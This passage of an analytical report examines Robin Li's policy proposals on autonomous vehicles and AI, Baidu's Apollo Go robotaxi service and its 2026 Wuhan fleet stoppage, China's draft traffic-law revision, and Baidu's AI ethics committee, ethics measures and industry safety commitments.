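- write rules on market access, insurance and accidents for Level 4 cars, which can drive themselves in most conditions, and license those that qualify.

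He gave competition as the reason, saying that the country with the more innovative policies would be first to commercialise driverless cars on a large scale and gain the advantage.

### From the 2022 proposal to the roads of 2026

Cities were the first to act. In August 2022, five months after the session, two big cities allowed Baidu to run a ride-hailing service with no driver or safety supervisor in the car, according to Wang and Yu. They were presumably Chongqing and Wuhan, which Li named in a speech in January 2023 as the places where Baidu had opened fully unmanned operations. At the end of 2022, Beijing gave Baidu and its rival Pony.ai licences to test fully unmanned cars. Li had asked for this, but Wang and Yu don't connect the permits with his proposal, and the cities could have had their own reasons for wanting the service.

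Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, grew quickly but missed the company's targets. In January 2022, Xinmin Weekly (2022) reported that the service planned to operate in 65 cities by 2025. In its report for the second quarter of 2026, Baidu said the service operated in 28 cities worldwide and had driven more than 240 million kilometres with nobody at the wheel, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026).

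On the evening of 31 March 2026, a large part of the Wuhan fleet stopped in the road. Ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日* (2026) gave the number as 80 to 100 cars, some on the city's ring roads, while the AI Incident Database lists at least 100. Police reported no injuries, although Ifeng described several rear-end collisions and a passenger who spent nearly two hours on an elevated road. Ifeng attributed the stoppage to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud platform, which led each car to follow its "minimal risk strategy" and stop where it was. FintecDaily noted in September that Baidu had still not published the cause.

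Judged by Li's first principle, stopping may have been the safe choice for each individual car. But no one controlled the hundred cars that blocked main roads at once, and the emergency buttons inside them brought little help.

Baidu suspended the Wuhan service the next day. San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* that China also stopped granting robotaxi authorisations for several months and resumed in July. Apollo Go returned to three Wuhan districts in early August, but FintecDaily found that customers in one of them could order a car and wait a long time without getting one.

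A mandatory national standard, which was awaiting approval in June, would require a driverless car to handle a lost connection itself rather than leave the problem to remote staff. By contrast, Li's 2022 proposal recommended that China make full use of 5G for remote control.

The law took longer than the permits. On 25 August 2026, more than four years after Li's request, the legislature's Standing Committee gave a revised Road Traffic Safety Law its first reading. It has a separate chapter on autonomous cars. The Beijing News's *道路交通安全法拟修订* (2026) sets out the main rules:

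- A car must pass a test of whether it follows the rules of the road, and its owner must register it.
- If it breaks a traffic rule while driving itself, the manufacturer or importer answers for it, and must produce the evidence if it thinks the system wasn't involved.
- Compulsory motor insurance applies, with the State Council to work out the details.
- Manufacturers must keep the cars and their data secure and may not exaggerate what they can do.

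The draft therefore covers the subjects Li listed, but it also gives manufacturers duties that don't appear in press accounts of his proposal. Wang Ying, a law professor at Renmin University, told Xinhua that the draft is a framework that deliberately leaves gaps for later rules. It doesn't settle who counts as the manufacturer when one company supplies the driving system and another builds the car, which matters to Baidu. The draft went out for public comment on 28 August and had apparently not had a second reading by early December. Li's influence on it is doubtful, since his request to "speed up" the revision implies that officials were already working on one.

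Apollo Go was still China's largest robotaxi operator in November 2026, according to Reuters' *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026). Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC* (2026) reported that Li said that month at APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, that its safety record was about ten times that of human drivers. If he was comparing crash rates, the figure would hardly reflect failures like the one in Wuhan, where the cars stopped and stayed still one night.

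### Lobbying or expert advice

Most of Li's proposals would have helped Baidu, and some described its products almost exactly. In May 2020 he suggested that cities work with "smart transport operators", which would supply a complete package and coordinate planning. Huanqiu reported that Baidu had launched such a package in April, had won contracts in Chongqing and Hefei, and had reached agreements with Nanjing and Guangzhou. Li said smart transport could improve traffic efficiency by 15% to 30%, a range that Xinmin Weekly later attributed to a Baidu simulation. In 2022 he proposed assessing how much operators of driverless cars reduce carbon emissions and testing personal carbon credits for green travel, according to China Daily's *Entrepreneur promotes intelligent transportation for green development* (2022). Baidu was one such operator. Li also used the Two Sessions to share company news,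 such as the plan for robotaxis in Changsha.

There is also good evidence for reading the proposals as expert advice. Li knew which rules were holding driverless cars back because his company kept running into them, and people without his stake agreed with parts of his assessment. Zheng Zhifeng, a law professor, told China Youth Daily (*道路交通安全法首次大修*, 2026) that the existing traffic law couldn't be applied directly to autonomous cars. Yang Diange, the dean of automobile engineering at Tsinghua University, expected Level 4 technology to arrive first in taxis, trucks and certain designated areas, which was roughly the rollout Li wanted the government to make possible. In Tsinghua University's *In the media*, a Professor Yang, apparently the same man, says that commercial operation helps the technology improve.

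Li's requests also fitted existing state plans. China Daily reported that eleven government bodies, including the National Development and Reform Commission, wanted highly autonomous vehicles in commercial use in some settings by 2025. Li's 2022 proposal offered practical suggestions for reaching that target.

Other technology executives also made proposals related to their own businesses. According to 01Caijing's list for 2020, the head of NetEase, which runs a music service, asked for support for digital music, and the chairman of the server maker Inspur called for AI computing centres. The CPPCC expects its members to speak for a sector, and chief executives usually know their own sector best.

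Li's advice was often sound, but his commercial interest probably affected which problems he raised. He wrote at length about barriers to Baidu's business but much less about how it should be restricted. His calls for protection against hackers and closer supervision of data security would have burdened the company only slightly. In 2022 he asked the government for rules on which driverless cars could enter the market. Press accounts of the proposal don't mention how safe he thought a car should be before it could operate without a supervisor inside.

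## Baidu's ethics rules and Li's statements after he left the advisory body

Li lost his CPPCC seat in January 2023, ten months after he asked the government to let driverless cars run without a supervisor on board. Yeh reported that the new National Committee had 2,172 members. William Ding Lei, founder of the gaming company NetEase, and Wang Xiaochuan, founder of the search engine Sogou, were also missing from the list. Without a seat, Li could not submit proposals in 2023 or 2024, and he made any later statements on AI policy as the head of Baidu.

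### Why the internet executives lost their seats

Pony Ma left the legislature in the same reshuffle. Chen Tianshi, chairman of the AI chip designer Cambricon, joined the CPPCC, and representatives of the chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong joined the legislature. The CPPCC also added 96 members from health and medicine, including two well-known COVID experts.

Chen wrote in the Reuters article *At China political meeting, internet bosses are out, chip execs are in* that Beijing wanted more people from the hardware industry because Washington was cutting off China's access to advanced technology. Angela Zhang, a law scholar at the University of Hong Kong, said in the same article that companies producing "hardcore technologies" were eclipsing consumer tech firms. Bloomberg also cited the technology race with the United States, along with Beijing's "lingering distrust for private enterprise" after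 a two-year campaign to rein in tech companies.

Both outlets inferred motives from lists of names, and neither quoted an official on why Li had left. The hardware explanation fits the newcomers better than it fits Li's departure, since his company was working on AI and driverless cars. The head of iFlytek, an AI company under American sanctions, kept a seat in the legislature. Distrust of private business can't fully explain Li's departure either, because Zhou Hongyi of the cybersecurity firm Qihoo 360 stayed in the CPPCC and less prominent executives from Alibaba and JD had seats there. Li's fame may have counted against him, or he may have been due for replacement after serving what were probably two full terms.

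Bloomberg also wrote that Li and Ma had championed "key policies that Beijing later went on to adopt", and expected their absence to weaken the internet industry's influence. It did not name the policies, and it loosely described Li as a member of the legislature, though he never served in it. Members who lose their seats on the advisory body can return, and its next full reshuffle is due in 2028.

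### Li's public position from 2023 to 2026

In May 2023 Li told the World Intelligence Congress in Tianjin that the greatest danger for humanity was stagnation and a lack of invention, not the uncertainty that innovation brings. According to China Daily, he also said that large models, the systems behind chatbots such as Baidu's Ernie Bot, would create jobs rather than reduce them. Earlier that year, prominent people in the United States had called for a six-month delay in developing such models.

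Stagnation does cause harm, as when people die waiting for a drug that arrives ten years late. But Li's comparison helps only with a choice between inventing and not inventing. Most safety rules don't force that choice, since a company that has to test a model for another three months still releases it.

Li was more even-handed in June at the Nishan Dialogue, a World Internet Conference event in Qufu. China Daily reported that he called for comprehensive legal frameworks, institutional systems and ethical standards, and for putting risk prevention first. He also wanted mechanisms that leave room to experiment and correct course. His call for legal frameworks went a little further than his 2019 proposal, which had asked for principles and guidelines, but he didn't say what any law should forbid.

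Around the Two Sessions of March 2024, Li talked mainly about growth. In an interview that CGTN's *Baidu chairman* (2024) summarised on 11 March, he said AI was at the core of China's "new quality productive forces", the leadership's term for growth driven by advanced technology. He also said that month that programming would gradually disappear as a profession. Several people working in information technology disagreed in *Industry Voices Differ on AI's Impact on Programming Jobs* (Liu, Liu and Zheng, 2024), saying AI was still too immature for that.

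In March 2025, during the annual session, People's Daily Online published an article under Li's name, *紧抓AI智能体爆发元年机遇 推动新质生产力加快发展*. Li welcomed the government's support for large models but complained that China still confined driverless cars mostly to small regional trials, with strict limits on the number of vehicles. He wanted larger fleets, access to city centres and service across whole cities, provided this was safe and controllable. The request followed on from his 2022 proposal. The article was the closest he came to writing another proposal, but government departments were not required to reply to it.

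The article restates only one of the four principles, that AI should help people learn and grow and not surpass or replace them. Li called this the "most basic" AI ethics, whereas in 2018 he had called safety and control the highest principle. Just before this passage in the article, he predicted that people would have AI with superhuman intelligence, and that everyone might get a brilliant AI lawyer, doctor and teacher. The two passages are consistent only if "surpass" means something like taking people's place, because an AI doctor with superhuman intelligence would surpass human doctors in the ordinary sense.

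Li seems to have had specialised systems in mind. In a November 2025 interview, published in January as *Baidu's Robin Li on China's Push to Diffuse AI Throughout Society* (Campbell, 2026), he said he didn't think much about artificial general intelligence, in the sense of one model that beats everyone at everything, and wasn't convinced it could exist. By then he had also changed his tone on jobs. He still expected AI to create more work in the long run, but acknowledged "downward pressure for employment" in the near term, and said Baidu had helped cities set up data-labelling centres that employ thousands of people.

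Li made his clearest statement on regulation in the same interview. He said there should be guardrails, but argued that the technology moves too fast for regulators to understand it better than the people who build it, so rules written in advance are likely to slow innovation. He said regulators should stay "a half step back", watch how the technology develops and then put in the right rules.

Waiting to regulate works reasonably well when mistakes are small and easy to fix, such as a chatbot's poor shopping advice, but badly when the first serious failure hurts many people. Li's point about knowledge can also support the opposite conclusion, because if developers understand the risks better than regulators do, the government has a good reason to make them disclose what they know before a release.

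Li did want early rules for driverless cars. He told Campbell that China bars self-driving cars from the road until a regulation allows them, while states such as Texas allow them when there is no regulation. A new rule could therefore open the Chinese market to Baidu. In both cases, Li preferred the timing that suited his company, though he might say that he wanted room to experiment and that only the legal starting point differed.

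At the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Li warned that fears of an AI bubble could come true because most companies had yet to earn much from their spending on AI, according to AsiaOne's *Baidu CEO says AI investment must deliver profits to avoid bubble* (2026). Yicai Global's *Unitree, Baidu Founders Split AI Outlooks* (2026) reported that he considered it most urgent to find uses of AI that raise revenue and profit. He also hoped that more countries would open their roads to robotaxis, according to 东方财富网's *李彦宏：自动驾驶安全性约为人类司机10倍* (2026). He had already claimed in the March 2025 article, a year before the stoppage in Wuhan, that robotaxis are ten times as safe as human drivers.

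### From speeches to an ethics committee

Baidu had begun to turn Li's principles into commitments while he was still in the CPPCC. It joined the Partnership on AI on 16 October 2018, and its AI leaders were to take part in working groups on labour, safety-critical systems, and fairness and accountability. Zhang Yaqin, then Baidu's president, said in the partnership's announcement that safety, fairness and transparency should not be "an afterthought".

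The membership lasted less than two years. IndiaAI reported that Baidu left amid growing tensions between China and the United States, and that the company cited financial constraints. A membership fee seems a small expense for a company of Baidu's size, so politics may have mattered more. Baidu said it still shared the group's vision and was discussing renewing its membership.

A statement by EOS at Federated Hermes, which presses companies on behalf of investors, seems to contradict this. EOS wrote in *Baidu* (2025) that Baidu had "reaffirmed its active participation" in the Partnership in 2020. Baidu could have done so before it left or while it was discussing renewal. The report of the exit is stronger evidence because it quotes Baidu talking about renewing its membership. Neither source mentions Baidu rejoining.

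In June 2023 Baidu released the ESG report in which Li restated his four principles. Baidu said in the press release, which MarTech Series carried, that it had contributed to nearly 100 standards on AI safety and ethics, in areas including algorithms, privacy and autonomous driving. Standards can be more useful than principles because an outsider can test a product against them. The release doesn't identify the standards or what Baidu contributed to them.

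Baidu set up its Technology Ethics Committee that October. The company announced it with its third-quarter results and said the committee would "guide the practices of technology professionals", according to the South China Morning Post's *Baidu names JD.com CEO as independent director and sets up ethics committee*. EOS dates the committee to November, probably because investors first heard of it then.

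Li Zhenyu, who had run Baidu's driverless-car business, apparently became head of the company's AI ethics committee. TechNode's *Baidu names new head of autonomous driving in reality check* (2023) cites an internal memo that gave him the post and made him an assistant to Robin Li. He knew the product in which a safety failure could most directly kill someone, but as a senior executive who answered to Robin Li, the chief executive, he was badly placed to overrule a launch that Robin Li wanted.

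Baidu may have created the committee to comply with new state rules rather than because of Li's principles. The Chinese government set out a top-level framework for technology ethics in 2022 and issued measures in 2023 that made institutions chiefly responsible for reviewing their own work, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. A large AI company would almost certainly need some kind of committee to carry out such reviews.

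### The Baidu AI Ethics Measures and the investor's request

Baidu published the Baidu AI Ethics Measures, its principles for governing AI, in August 2024. EOS says they build on Li's four principles and cover core principles, oversight by the Technology Ethics Committee, continuing training in AI, work on industry standards, and engagement with stakeholders.

According to EOS's summary, the committee is in charge of oversight, which the four principles of 2018 did not provide. An engineer with doubts about a product can now take them to the committee. But the summary doesn't specify which products the committee must review, whether it reviews them before launch, or whether it can stop one. Those powers matter more than the list of values, because a committee that can only advise would leave the final decision to the managers responsible for the product.

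EOS had been asking Baidu for something like the Measures for five years. Its staff raised the ethics of autonomous driving while attending a driverless-car trial at Baidu's headquarters in 2019, and asked the company to develop and publish AI principles.

EOS wrote to Li, as chairman and chief executive, in 2020. Baidu explained in detail how it blocked harmful content, trained customers to use AI, collected user feedback and reduced bias in its algorithms. EOS offered to meet at Baidu's offices in 2022 and asked again in 2023. After the third-quarter results, EOS wrote again to say that it welcomed a committee but that investors also wanted published principles. They met in Beijing in 2024, after the Measures were published.

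EOS presents this as successful engagement, and its persistence may have helped. But as an investor describing its own work, EOS has a reason to emphasise its influence. Baidu was also under other pressures by then, as it was selling generative AI to many more customers and the state was tightening its rules on ethics review. The long delay also suggests that EOS had little leverage on its own.

At the meeting, EOS suggested that Baidu describe "no-go" areas, meaning uses of AI that carry an unacceptable risk, so the Measures presumably did not already include such a list. Li's 2019 call for restricted areas depended on international agreement, whereas EOS was asking for a decision that Baidu could make alone, such as refusing to sell employers software that guesses people's emotions.

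Such a list may leave out dangers nobody has thought of yet, and a badly worded ban could block a useful product, but a company can deal with both problems by revising the list. The harder problem for Baidu is commercial, because it can lose customers by publicly refusing some kinds of work, and outsiders can easily check whether it keeps to that refusal.

Baidu released its next ESG report on 28 April 2025, according to Sustainability Tracker's *Baidu Sustainability Actions*. EOS had asked Baidu to give examples in future reports of how it helps workers learn to use AI. Baidu reported 5.92 million people trained in AI by December 2024, above its earlier goal of five million. Published summaries of the report don't mention a list of no-go areas.

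### The industry's safety commitments

Baidu also signed a set of promises that it had not written alone. In December 2024 its main operating company was among the first 17 signatories of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Zhipu signed as well. The signatories promised to:

- name a leader responsible for AI safety, set up specialised teams and define "realistic safety risk baselines";
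- test models before releasing or updating them, including with red teams, which are experts who try to make a system misbehave;
- protect training data from tampering, encrypt operational data and control who can see it;
- monitor the hardware and software that AI runs on, and prepare emergency procedures with clear responsibility for incidents;
- tell people what a model can do, where its limits lie and what risks it carries;
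- study the risks of new systems such as AI agents and robots, including "uncontrollable elements", and share the findings.

These promises give "safe and controllable" much more practical content than Li did in 2018. They also cover responsibility for failures, which his four principles left out. Their weak point is that each company defines its own baseline and decides what counts as realistic, with no penalty for breaking a promise.

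Baidu had promised emergency procedures and improvements after an incident in its infrastructure. The stoppage in Wuhan in 2026, when its cars lost their connection, seems to have been such an incident. But the commitments don't require a company to publish the cause of a failure, so Baidu could stay silent about the cause without clearly breaking them.

Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, compared the Chinese text with the commitments AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul. Both texts call for red-teaming and openness about what models can do, sometimes in identical language. The Seoul signatories also agreed to identify red lines, or levels of risk they would not cross, and to plan what to do if a model reached one. The Chinese commitments have stronger requirements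 on data security but no comparable focus on red lines. Singer suggests that Beijing may have seen red lines as too restrictive when it wanted AI to lift the economy.

That may also help explain why Baidu had no list of no-go areas when EOS asked for one. A company takes a commercial risk when it sets itself stricter limits than its government requires or its competitors adopt, though nothing prevented Baidu from taking that risk. Zhipu signed both sets of commitments.

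Voluntary promises in China can become law. Singer notes that the same industry alliance, guided by the industry ministry, made recommendations in 2019 and 2020 that later became the basis for regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. In July 2025 CAICT, a think tank under the ministry, and several partners released the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework*, which added international cooperation and protection against the risks of the most advanced AI. CAICT planned to work with signatories on disclosure and testing, which would make it easier to see whether they kept their promises.

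The following month, a draft from the industry ministry, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2025), called for companies to set up their own ethics committees to review AI or pay an outside body to do it. The ministry and nine other agencies issued the final rules on 3 April 2026, three days after Baidu's cars stopped in Wuhan.
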